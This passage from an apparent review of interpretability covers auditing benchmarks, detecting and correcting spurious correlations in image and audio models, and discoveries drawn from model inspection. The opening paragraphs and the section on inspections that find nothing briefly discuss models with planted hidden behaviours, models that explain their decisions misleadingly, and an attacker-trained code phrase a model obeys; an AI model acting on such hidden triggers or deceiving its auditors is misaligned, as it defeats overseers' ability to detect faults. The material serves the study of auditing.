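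*Pando* (2026) identifies another way to overrate internal tools. An auditor who receives a tool may ask better questions, and the answers alone may reveal the behaviour. The benchmark therefore gives every method the same record of questions and answers, and varies whether the model explains its decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. So internal access is most useful for models whose explanations can't be trusted, which are also the models that auditors worry about most.

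Developers have begun to use internal evidence on their own models. Orgad and colleagues count Anthropic's analysis of activations during a 2025 safety audit of Claude among the practical successes of interpretability. They also point out that most such methods need the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply them to commercial models whose weights are secret. Auditors can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this is becoming less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This strengthens the case for internal tools, even though they did worse than prompting in AuditBench.

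### Faults that nobody suspects

Explanations are most often promoted as a way to discover faults, but in many demonstrations the researchers already knew the fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the inspector doesn't know the fault. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added one of three confounders (a hospital tag, stripes, or a blurred background) to the images of a single class. They called a network faulty if adding the confounder to images of other classes made the network assign more than 85% of them to that class, and sound if it did so for fewer than 10%.

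When the researchers looked at images with the tag, the heatmaps of faulty networks highlighted it. For hand X-rays, the similarity between these heatmaps and one showing only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the heatmaps of sound networks also highlighted the tag, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61. An inspector who saw a highlighted tag could easily conclude that a network relied on it when the network actually ignored it. Concept directions produced fewer false alarms, but neither method worked well for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

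On images without the confounder, the explanations gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. The same would happen with our X-ray network, because relevance propagation assigns an untagged patient's whole score to the shadow. An inspector who saw only untagged films would conclude that the network detects shadows.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some participants that the model might rely on a confounder. The table gives the median answers.

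| Explanation shown | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The median fell below the neutral 3 in only one case, where people had been warned and saw scores for concepts that included the confounder. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for unknown confounders. The explanations still made people hesitate, but not enough to reject the faulty model. Even without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave it a 3, while those who saw no explanation gave it a 4.

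*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown confounders. It also compares the explanations of faulty models with those of sound ones. A measurable difference between the two is encouraging, but an inspector usually has no sound copy of the model for comparison. Later user studies have not settled the matter. For example, the fraud reviewers in the 2026 experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues judged single cases rather than whether the model had a fault.

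In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) deliberately planted a fault in an audio model. They trained the model to recognise emotions in recorded speech, then trained it again after adding coughs only to the recordings labelled "happy". The AUROC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so the fault looked like an improvement by the usual measure.

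To explain a prediction, they cut the recording into 0.1-second pieces and ran the model on about 3,000 versions with different pieces silenced. They then trained a simpler model, a random forest, to predict the score from which pieces were silenced, and used it to rank the pieces by importance. This ranking identified the coughs with an average AUROC of 0.92.

Bolaños and colleagues believe that such explanations would also expose the problem to a developer who did not know about it. This is plausible, because anyone who plays back the highlighted moment will hear a cough. But they compared the ranking with cough positions they already knew, so they did not test whether someone could discover the fault. In their example, the model trained without added coughs also gave the cough some importance, much as Adebayo and colleagues' networks without the fault seemed to use the tag. A developer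 would therefore have to hear coughs highlighted in many happy recordings, then add coughs to other recordings and see whether the answer changed to "happy".

### When an inspection finds nothing

An inspector may find nothing because they looked at the wrong inputs. If a tag appears on one film in 100 and an inspector looks at 50 random films, the chance that none of them has a tag is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The inspector would need to look at about 300 films to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one tag. If the model reacts to something that is absent from the collection, such as a code phrase that an attacker has trained it to obey, even inspecting every film would not reveal that reaction.

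Even with the right inputs, a method can't reveal a fault it can't represent. A heatmap can't show whether colour or shape mattered, a list of concepts leaves out any that nobody thought to include, and sparse autoencoders tend to miss rare features. People may also fail to recognise a fault that the results show clearly, as the dog-classifier study suggests.

A clean result therefore means little unless we know how often the same inspection would have caught a fault that was there. Planted faults offer a way to estimate this. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and we use an audit that catches 58% of such behaviours, the best rate in AuditBench, and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability is still

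0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5%

This is probably too optimistic. All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour and the auditor always made ten guesses, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, or how it would choose among its ten guesses. The 58% is also an average over behaviours that researchers planted, and the audit may catch fewer of those that arise by accident.

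## Correcting a model once a fault is found

When an inspection finds a fault, developers have to stop the model from relying on the confounder without damaging what it has learned about the task. Switching off suspect neurons may not be enough, as with the skin-cancer network in the previous section. Other methods change the training objective, the activations or the training data, and they differ in what people have to know before using them.

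| Method | What it changes | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution penalty | The training objective | A mask of the irrelevant region in each image |
| Projection (P-ClArC) | The activations in one layer | Labels showing which images in a sample contain the confounder |
| Direction penalty (RR-ClArC) | The training objective | The same labels |
| Worst-group training (Group DRO) | The training objective | The class and confounder label of every image |
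| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | The last layer | A set with equal numbers of images from every group |
| Counterfactuals (CFKD) | The training data | An image generator, and a teacher who can label what it produces |

### Penalties and projections

The most direct correction is to penalise a model for using parts of the input that people consider irrelevant. During training, a program computes an attribution for each image and minimises

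loss = prediction error + λ × the sum of squared attributions in the irrelevant region

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the X-ray network, the tag has an attribution of 3 for a patient with a shadow and a tag, which adds 9λ to the loss. If λ is large enough, relying on the shadow becomes the cheaper option. A mask works for a tag in a corner, but not for the colour of a tissue slide, which lies on the same pixels as the cells. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, add that attributions can't highlight the absence of a feature, which a model may also use as a clue.

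Any successful correction of the X-ray network lowers its accuracy on the original data, from 90% when it relies on the tag to 80% when it relies on the shadow. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that penalties meant to help models generalise often disappoint because they raise the ordinary error too much. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible while keeping the ordinary error at its minimum. That rule would leave the X-ray network's fault in place, because relying on the tag gives the lowest error.

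Class artifact compensation, or ClArC, deals with the confounder inside the network. Developers first compute the confounder's concept direction v in one layer, using images from a single class so that the direction doesn't also follow the disease. The projective version, P-ClArC, then gives every image the same amount of the confounder:

a′ = a − (v · a) v + (v · z) v

Here a is the image's activation, v has length 1, and z is the average activation of images without the confounder.

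Take a confounder direction v = (0.6, 0.8), an activation a = (2, 3) and a reference activation z = (1, 0.5). The component of a along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, and the component of z is 1.0. The projection subtracts the difference, 2.6 × v = (1.56, 2.08), which changes the activation to (0.44, 0.92). If the network represents the disease along the first axis, the disease signal falls from 2 to 0.44, and a sick patient may now look healthy. A signal along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v, would stay at −0.2. The method is therefore safe only if the directions for the confounder and the disease are nearly perpendicular. It also removes the confounder for every class, even one for which the same feature is a legitimate clue.

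A later version, RR-ClArC, leaves the activations alone and penalises the model's sensitivity to the concept:

loss = prediction error + λ × (gradient of the output with respect to the activations · v)²

Developers can switch this penalty off for particular classes, but it has the same problem with overlapping directions. If the output equals the first activation, its gradient is (1, 0) and its sensitivity to v is 0.6. Training would then penalise the network by 0.36λ for using the disease signal.

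### Balancing the groups

Other methods divide the images into groups by class and confounder. The X-ray data has four groups: 45 sick patients with a tag, 5 sick patients without one, 5 healthy patients with a tag, and 45 healthy patients without one. The network classifies all patients in the two large groups correctly and misclassifies all those in the two small ones, so its average group accuracy is 50% and its worst group accuracy is 0%. If the shadow is equally common in tagged and untagged patients with the same diagnosis, the shadow rule classifies 80% of each group correctly.

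Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) aims to improve performance on the worst group by giving more weight to groups on which the model has been doing badly. Measured by worst-group accuracy, the shadow rule scores 80% and the alternative scores 0%. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using a set with equal numbers from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already contain the right feature, as in the X-ray network, where h1 − h2/2 recovers the shadow. Both methods struggle when a group is tiny, because a large network can memorise the few images in it and then make no training errors on them to correct.

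Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) fills the small groups with new images. For each training image, a program looks for a small, realistic change that changes the classifier's prediction. For a healthy patient without a tag, this might be adding a tag. A teacher, ideally a human expert, judges that the altered film still shows a healthy patient, so it is added to the training data with the label "healthy". If the program had instead drawn a real shadow, the teacher would have agreed with the new prediction and the film would not have been needed. After retraining, the share of altered images on which the teacher and model agree estimates how well the correction worked. The method does not require knowing the confounder beforehand, and it can work even when the small groups are empty.

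### The 2026 reproduction study

In April 2026 Delzer and Bender compared all of these methods except the attribution penalty. The comparison isn't independent, because both also wrote the 2025 paper on CFKD, with Bender as first author. Five of the nine average scores for CFKD are the same as in that paper.

The study used the squares, watermarked faces and tissue images described in the previous section, and two further datasets. One tested whether the network could recognise blond hair, with gender as the confounder. The other tested whether it could distinguish primordial ovarian follicles from growing ones. Biologists tell them apart by counting layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. The follicle dataset kept its natural imbalance, with 82% of its 1,507 images following this size pattern.

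The other four datasets came in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class had the confounder value typical of that class. In the asymmetric version, only one class was skewed this way, and the other was evenly split. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so its smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each version and applied every correction method to that network. The table gives the average group accuracy on test images, in percent, when the methods received the true group labels, which CFKD doesn't use.

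| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | **94.5** | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | **92.4** | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | **79.6** | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | **86.6** | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | **79.1** | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
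| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | **87.2** | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | **81.3** | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | **81.8** |
| Follicles | 72.5 | **83.9** | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7 | **84.1** | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Mean worst group accuracy | 22.3 | **63.4** | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

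The three methods that use explanations (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) generally did better than the two that don't. CFKD was the most consistent, with the best average group accuracy on six of the nine versions. It was also the only method that helped much with blond hair, where the confounder is the most complex.

The results on the medical images were different. On the two tissue versions and the follicles, CFKD averaged 79.3% against 77.6% for Group DRO, a small difference given that only one network was trained per version. CFKD's mean worst-group accuracy on those three was 49.6%, the lowest of the five methods, while Group DRO had the highest at 65.4%. On the asymmetric tissue data, CFKD reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because it takes a pathologist to judge whether a generated tissue image is realistic. A hospital that cares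 most about patients in the rarest group would have reason to prefer Group DRO here.

The experiment also put DFR at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse training images, with only eight per group. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so retraining changed little. For the follicles, DFR had 93 images per group, and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. There, DFR came within 1.2 points of CFKD and had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method, 70.8%.

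### Labels, luck and teachers

True group labels are rarely available, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from spectral relevance analysis. On the four versions where that analysis failed, CFKD is the only usable method in the table. On the other five, mean accuracy fell by about one point for Group DRO and by three to four points for DFR and the two ClArC methods. Some individual drops were much larger. On the follicles, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the accuracy of the uncorrected network.

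The small validation groups also made it hard to choose each method's settings reliably. The ClArC methods require a choice of layer and several other settings, and Delzer and Bender picked the combination with the best average group accuracy on the validation images. When a group has only two images, one image moves that average by 12.5 points. The symmetric versions have four images in groups of this size. A network that gets them right only half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right, so a search through 100 such networks would find about six that look perfect on the small groups by luck, if their errors are independent.

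The results show signs of this. For asymmetric blond hair, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied at the first layer, but it would have done best on the test images at the sixth. On the symmetric squares, RR-ClArC scored 79.6% with true labels and 86.8% with automatic ones, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. DFR and Group DRO have fewer settings to choose, so their scores depend less on a lucky choice.

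CFKD avoids group labels by relying on a teacher, which in this study was a network trained on balanced data. A developer with enough balanced data to train such a teacher could use it directly, so the teacher network here stands in for a human expert. That expert would have to judge about 4,000 generated images for every 1,000 real ones. Bender and colleagues did try a human teacher, on the squares with a weaker confounder, and the network being corrected improved, though less than with a network as teacher. When the teacher answered at random, its accuracy fell to chance, so the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from the extra images.

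CFKD depends on the image generator as much as on the teacher. When Bender and colleagues replaced their own method of generating counterfactuals with three others, none improved on the uncorrected model's 55.3% for the symmetric tissue data. Anyone using CFKD on a new kind of image would need to check the generated images first.

### Taking the confounder out of the images

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, clean the training images themselves, with the aim of protecting any network that someone trains on them later. Their method, DictXAI, writes each image as a weighted sum of small patterns:

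image = α1 × d1 + α2 × d2 + … + remainder

The patterns d come from a fixed dictionary and might be short pen strokes. Most of the weights α are zero. An attribution method divides the model's output among the patterns instead of among the pixels, and the program subtracts the patterns responsible for the confounder. Because the patterns are pieces of images rather than activations, the same dictionary works for different networks.

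The researchers tested this on handwritten digits by adding a stripe, a dotted line or a signature to every 6 in the training data. They learned a dictionary of 400 patterns from the marked images, removed the patterns whose attributions overlapped most with the mark, and trained the network on the cleaned images. On test images where the mark appeared equally often on every digit, removing 1.0 to 5.8% of the patterns worked best, bringing accuracy within 0.7 points of a network trained on unmarked images. Removing pixels, square patches or wave patterns instead worked less well, often because it left visible damage.

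This is close to the ideal result, but the test favored the program. The program received a mask showing the exact position of the mark. Someone with that mask could try painting the mark over in black, but the comparison did not include this option. The figure of 0.7 points also comes from using the test results to choose how many patterns to remove. It is unclear how well the experiment supports the claim about later networks, because the main text describes training a new network from scratch, while the supplement describes further training of the old one.

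### Better data and ordinary training

The simplest way to fix an unbalanced dataset is to collect the missing cases. Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data as the teacher, but they left its accuracy out of their results tables. The tables therefore don't show how much of the accuracy gap between training on unbalanced and balanced data the corrections close.

Whether collecting more real images is practical depends partly on how rare the missing cases are. To balance the 800 training images of a symmetric version, a developer would need 384 more for each of the two small groups, or 768 in total. If a hospital can request those cases, labelling them is less work than judging about 4,000 generated images. But if each kind makes up 1% of incoming images, the developer would have to search some 38,400 images to find enough. Generated counterfactuals are most attractive when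 the missing cases are this rare or don't exist yet. The follicle results suggest that even a hundred or so real images per group can make DFR competitive, although the confounder there was also weaker.

A developer can also rebalance existing data by showing the network the rare images more often. Müller and Berens (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, on datasets that included about 100,000 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the confounder was the patient's sex. They combined rebalancing with methods that separate information about the disease from information about the confounder inside the network. The combination worked better than rebalancing alone and took similar computing time.

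Earlier benchmarks were less encouraging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods designed to help models perform well under new conditions, including Group DRO. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven collections of images, each time holding back one type of image, such as sketches, for testing. Ordinary training, done carefully, matched the state of the art on all seven collections. It also beat the best published results on four of them, by 0.8 to 2.0 points, though the larger network used on three of those four probably helped. They concluded that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings, which was also a problem for the ClArC methods six years later.

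The two studies can be reconciled because they gave the methods different information. The 2020 benchmark did not specify which feature was the confounder, so the methods had to infer what stays the same across several types of image. Delzer and Bender supplied exact confounder labels or a well-informed teacher. Special methods seem to help most when the fault is already known, and an inspection can identify it.

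Newer methods report high scores, but these may not hold on other tests, and the comparisons with competing methods may not be fair. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds, a popular test in which the background usually matches the type of bird, but only 59.6% on a harder test where one group was missing from the training data. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) suggests that some methods may have become overfitted to Waterbirds. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) ran competing methods with their authors' recommended settings and did not tune them to its own data, which may have made those methods look weaker than they are.

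## From a model's patterns to new knowledge about the world

When an inspection shows that a model relies on something experts did not expect, the data may be faulty, or the experts may have missed a fact. The corrections in the previous section are for faulty data. A researcher who hopes for a discovery spends most of their effort ruling out such a fault.

Accurate predictions alone do not amount to a discovery. King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that people usually choose a predictive model's problem, data and measure of success, and that the model need not contain any hypothesis that explains its predictions. By contrast, Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes, represented competing hypotheses as statements in logic, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each. Adam's hypotheses were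 explicit from the start, whereas researchers must extract any hypotheses from a trained network before they can test them.

### From a prediction to a finding

Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, describes how mathematicians and theoretical physicists use a trained network as a source of patterns, which they then try to state precisely and prove. In an empirical science, researchers test the patterns with new data and experiments instead of proving them.

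| Step | For the finding to be unknown | For the finding to be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model that predicts well | It should do better than a model limited to known predictors | It should predict well outside its training data |
| Find what the model relies on | The method must be able to return patterns that nobody listed in advance | The explanation must be faithful, and the pattern should reappear when someone retrains the model |
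| State the pattern as a hypothesis | Nobody has already published it | It must be precise enough to fail |
| Test it with a simple model on independent data | It should add something to known predictors | It must hold where people collected the data differently |
| Run an experiment | The result should rule out explanations that people already had | Changing the suspected cause should change the outcome |

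The simple model in the fourth step receives only the property named in the hypothesis, so nothing else that the large model learned can help it.

The data also have to come from places that don't share the training data's incidental patterns. A rule based on the tag in the X-ray example would pass this test on new patients from the same hospitals and fail only on patients from hospitals that use tags differently.

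### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) goes through the first four steps. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they lead to discoveries. It examined Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente had trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, including the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. The tokens also recorded methylation, small chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active.

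Prima Mente trained a second network on the activations of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease. This network first combines the fragments from each region of the genome, then combines the regions into a prediction for the patient. The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease. Patients and controls were similar in age and sex.

Goodfire began with probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less well. Length is close to the number of tokens the model receives, so it is unsurprising that the layer represents it, and a probe can't show that the diagnosis depends on it. Goodfire therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted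 for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

Fragment length has a known biological meaning, which is an advantage because, as Gambhir and colleagues note, researchers often understand part of a network without being able to relate it to anything in their field. In a cell, DNA winds around clusters of proteins called nucleosomes, which shield it from the enzymes that cut up DNA when the cell dies. About 147 base pairs, the rungs of the DNA ladder, wind around each cluster, and a connecting piece brings the typical fragment to 167. Goodfire also found that fragments of increasing length trace a U-shaped curve through the activations, and took its shape as a sign that Pleiades represents lengths near 147 and 167 with special precision. But the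 study describes the curvature near 167 as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another, so this part of the evidence is hard to weigh.

To test the hypothesis that fragment lengths in certain regions differ between people with and without Alzheimer's, Goodfire computed seven measures in each of 354 regions, such as the average length and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core. This gave 2,478 candidate features. For each person and measure, it replaced the values with their ranks among the regions. If a laboratory's procedure shortened every fragment by the same amount, the ranks of the average lengths would not change. Goodfire then drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 features that its selection procedure chose in at least 90 of them. Resampling guards against features that depend on a few unusual people, but not against a quirk of the whole cohort,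 which is present in every resample.

A logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) used these 11 features to make predictions for 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA. Goodfire repeated the procedure with methylation, and with estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

| Features | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
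| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, which is evidence of some signal in this cohort. The evidence that fragment length works better than methylation is weaker, because their intervals overlap from 0.56 to 0.79. If 12 of the 25 people had the disease, the AUROC would be based on 12 × 13 = 156 patient-control pairs. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 13/156, or about 0.08, which is more than the gain from adding the other two kinds of feature.

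The combined classifier scored only 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.62. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the pattern may be specific to Alzheimer's. But the classifier would also fail on Parkinson's if it had picked up a quirk shared by the two Alzheimer's cohorts, which both come from Oxford but differ in age and in how doctors made the diagnosis. Goodfire acknowledges that its sample is small and geographically narrow, and that fragment length may track a confounder instead of the disease.

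The word "novel" in the title is also a little strong. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review of research on such fragments, describes an exploratory study from 2020 in which Alzheimer's patients had lower concentrations of fragments of about 166 and 500 base pairs than healthy older people. Goodfire may still be right that nobody had applied fragment patterns to Alzheimer's *systematically*, in which case the inspection brought attention back to a neglected idea. Average fragment length alone would probably not have been enough to distinguish patients from healthy people. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 controls and found median lengths of 167 and 165 base pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451). This doesn't contradict Goodfire, whose features compare regions within the same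 person.

Fragment patterns have many possible confounders. According to the review, the share of short fragments in healthy people's blood rose within 30 minutes of a meal and showed the opposite trend after two hours. If a clinic drew patients' blood after breakfast and the controls' blood before it, a model could learn to detect who had eaten rather than who was ill. The type of blood tube, the centrifuge settings and the preparation for sequencing can also distort the patterns. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, which covers 1,446 people, reports that both the sizes of fragments and their pattern across the genome also change with age. Ranking regions within each person removes a uniform shift, but not a change that affects some regions more than others.

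Goodfire described validation in larger cohorts as under way, but no result seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The trade publication GEN reports that a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK is using Pleiades, and that the model has an 89% success rate in detecting early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97% when combined with protein markers. These figures concern the whole model, not the hypothesis about fragment length. A larger study of fragment patterns, *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, included 1,576 people, some with neurodegenerative conditions, but its classifier was for liver disease. Johns Hopkins Medicine's announcement of those results, *AI-Based Liquid Biopsy May Detect Liver Fibrosis, Cirrhosis and Chronic Disease Signals* (2026), adds that the patterns may reflect chronic disease more broadly. Any illness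 more common among Alzheimer's patients could therefore be another confounder.

### A class of antibiotics

Researchers can make and test a molecule more easily than they can change the fragments in someone's blood and observe the effect. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues measured whether 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infection, and whether they harmed human cells. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and then made predictions for 12,076,365 compounds.

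A search program removed atoms and bonds from promising compounds to find a small part of each molecule that the model would still predict to be highly active by itself. Compounds that share such a part form a candidate class. The researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were concentrated in these classes. One class worked against bacteria that resist methicillin, a standard antibiotic, and lowered the number of bacteria in infected mice.

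The mouse experiments are evidence from outside the model, though they don't show that the compounds are safe or effective in people. This evidence is valid whether or not the explanation was faithful. The explanation might not have been faithful because part of a molecule may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's score for it could be misleading, much like its output for a photograph with a black square over it. An unfaithful explanation would have led the researchers to compounds that failed in the laboratory. The explanation also gives chemists an obvious next experiment, altering the shared part to see whether the activity disappears.

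### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians describe it by quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent but not cut. One of these, the signature σ(K), is a whole number that can be calculated from a drawing of the knot K. Others, such as volume, describe the geometry of the curved space around the knot.

In 2021 researchers at DeepMind, working with university mathematicians, trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. As Halverson recounts, they ranked the inputs by the gradient of the output and found that only a handful mattered. Imagine a thin tube around the knot. In the geometry of its surface, a trip the short way round corresponds to a complex number μ, and a trip the long way round to a number λ. The mathematicians defined a new quantity,

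slope(K) = the real part of λ/μ

and noticed that it is roughly twice the signature. For the figure-eight knot, for example, λ/μ is about 3.46i, whose real part is 0, and the signature is 0 too.

Their first conjecture was that the gap between the slope and twice the signature never exceeds a constant times the volume, plus another constant. Several large collections of knots supported this, but the mathematicians then managed to construct knots that broke the rule. The theorem they proved in the end is

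|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) / inj(K)³

where c is the same for all knots, vol(K) is the volume, and the injectivity radius inj(K) is small if the space contains a very short closed path. Halving the injectivity radius allows a gap eight times as large. The false conjecture had passed every test on independent data, so in this case only the attempt to prove it revealed the mistake.

Nobody disputes the theorem, but critics question how much the network contributed to it. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in a 2021 review that the network's role was small and that conventional statistics would probably have been enough. He sees deep learning mainly as a way to rule out many possible conjectures and leave a few worth studying. Later work suggests that the problem did not need a large network. In 2024 Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues predicted the signature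 with 81.6% accuracy using a network of about 200 parameters, designed so that people can read its functions. DeepMind's network had about 300,000 parameters and reached 78%.

Halverson favours this way of finding conjectures but advises trying simple models first, because they often perform as well as deep networks on structured mathematical data. Halverson and colleagues applied logistic regression to a family of about 4 × 10⁷⁵⁵ geometries from string theory. They used the fitted model to conjecture a new rule for when a symmetry called E6 appears, then proved it. Inspecting a network can also lead back to known mathematics. When networks were trained to recognise loops that only look knotted, their confidence followed the degree of the Jones polynomial, a well-known knot invariant.

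### Equations from data

A formula is easier to test than a list of important inputs, because it gives a definite prediction for every case. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. King traces it to BACON, an early program by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others that looked for constant ratios and products. In Kepler's third law, for example, the square of a planet's orbital period divided by the cube of its distance from the Sun is the same for every planet.

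Vinuesa and colleagues describe two main approaches today. Genetic programming builds formulas out of simple operations, varies them, and keeps those that are both short and accurate. Sparse regression starts from a fixed list of possible terms and looks for the fewest that describe the data. Suppose a population grows at rates of 0.9, 1.6, 2.5 and 1.6 when its size x is 1, 2, 5 and 8. Given the terms 1, x, x² and x³, the program finds

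rate = x − 0.1x²

and drops the other two. The formula predicts that growth will stop at a size of 10, which lies outside the data, so someone can go and check. Vinuesa and colleagues report that sparse regression has produced new models of turbulence, plasmas and geophysical flows.

Neither approach requires a neural network, so a formula found in this way is an example of transparency only when researchers fit it to what a network has learned. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network to predict the concentration of dark matter in a simulated universe, then fitted formulas to the functions inside it. The resulting formula was less accurate than the network on the training data, with an average error of 0.081 compared with 0.063. It was more accurate on data of a kind held back from training, where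 its error was 0.089 and the network's was 0.142. This result comes from a simulation, so it doesn't show that the formula describes the real universe.

Pablo Lemos, Cranmer and colleagues later built Newton's second and third laws of motion into a network and trained it on 30 years of data on the movements of the Sun, planets and large moons. Symbolic regression on the network recovered Newton's law of gravity, and the network also yielded the masses of the bodies. The result is good evidence that the method can extract a true law from real observations, but recovering a known law is easier than finding an unknown one, because people who know the answer can recognise which assumptions and which formula are right.

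### Artefacts and causes

The main objection to making discoveries by inspecting a model is that the model reflects whatever its data contain, including the habits of the people who collected them. A faithful attribution shows which factors drive the model's output, but those factors may not drive the disease being studied.

A pattern that is real but not causal poses a different problem from an artefact. If Alzheimer's changes the lengths of DNA fragments, a blood test could use those lengths to help diagnose the disease, even though changing them would not treat it. A diagnostic marker therefore needs evidence that it is not an artefact, and a drug target also needs evidence of causation.

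An independent cohort helps to rule out an artefact only if the artefact is absent from that cohort. For fragment length, the most convincing test would use people from several countries, with the same tubes, handling and rules about meals for patients and controls. A laboratory could also split each blood sample, process the halves differently, and see whether Goodfire's 11 features change. This would test directly for artefacts caused by processing, without recruiting thousands of patients. Finding out whether the disease itself changes fragment length would take other work, such as following healthy people for years and sampling their blood before any diagnosis.

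Goodfire more modestly defends interpretability as a tool for "hypothesis triage", a way to choose what to test first. An invented example shows how this could help. Suppose 10 of 2,478 candidate features reflect a disease, and a statistical test passes 80% of the real ones and 5% of the worthless ones. If researchers test everything, 8 real features and about 123 worthless ones pass, so only 6% of those that pass are real. Now suppose that inspecting a model produces a shortlist of 50 features that includes 5 of the real ones. About 4 real and 2 worthless features pass, so 64% of those that pass are real. The shortlist leaves out half of the real features, but the researchers can follow up every feature that passes.

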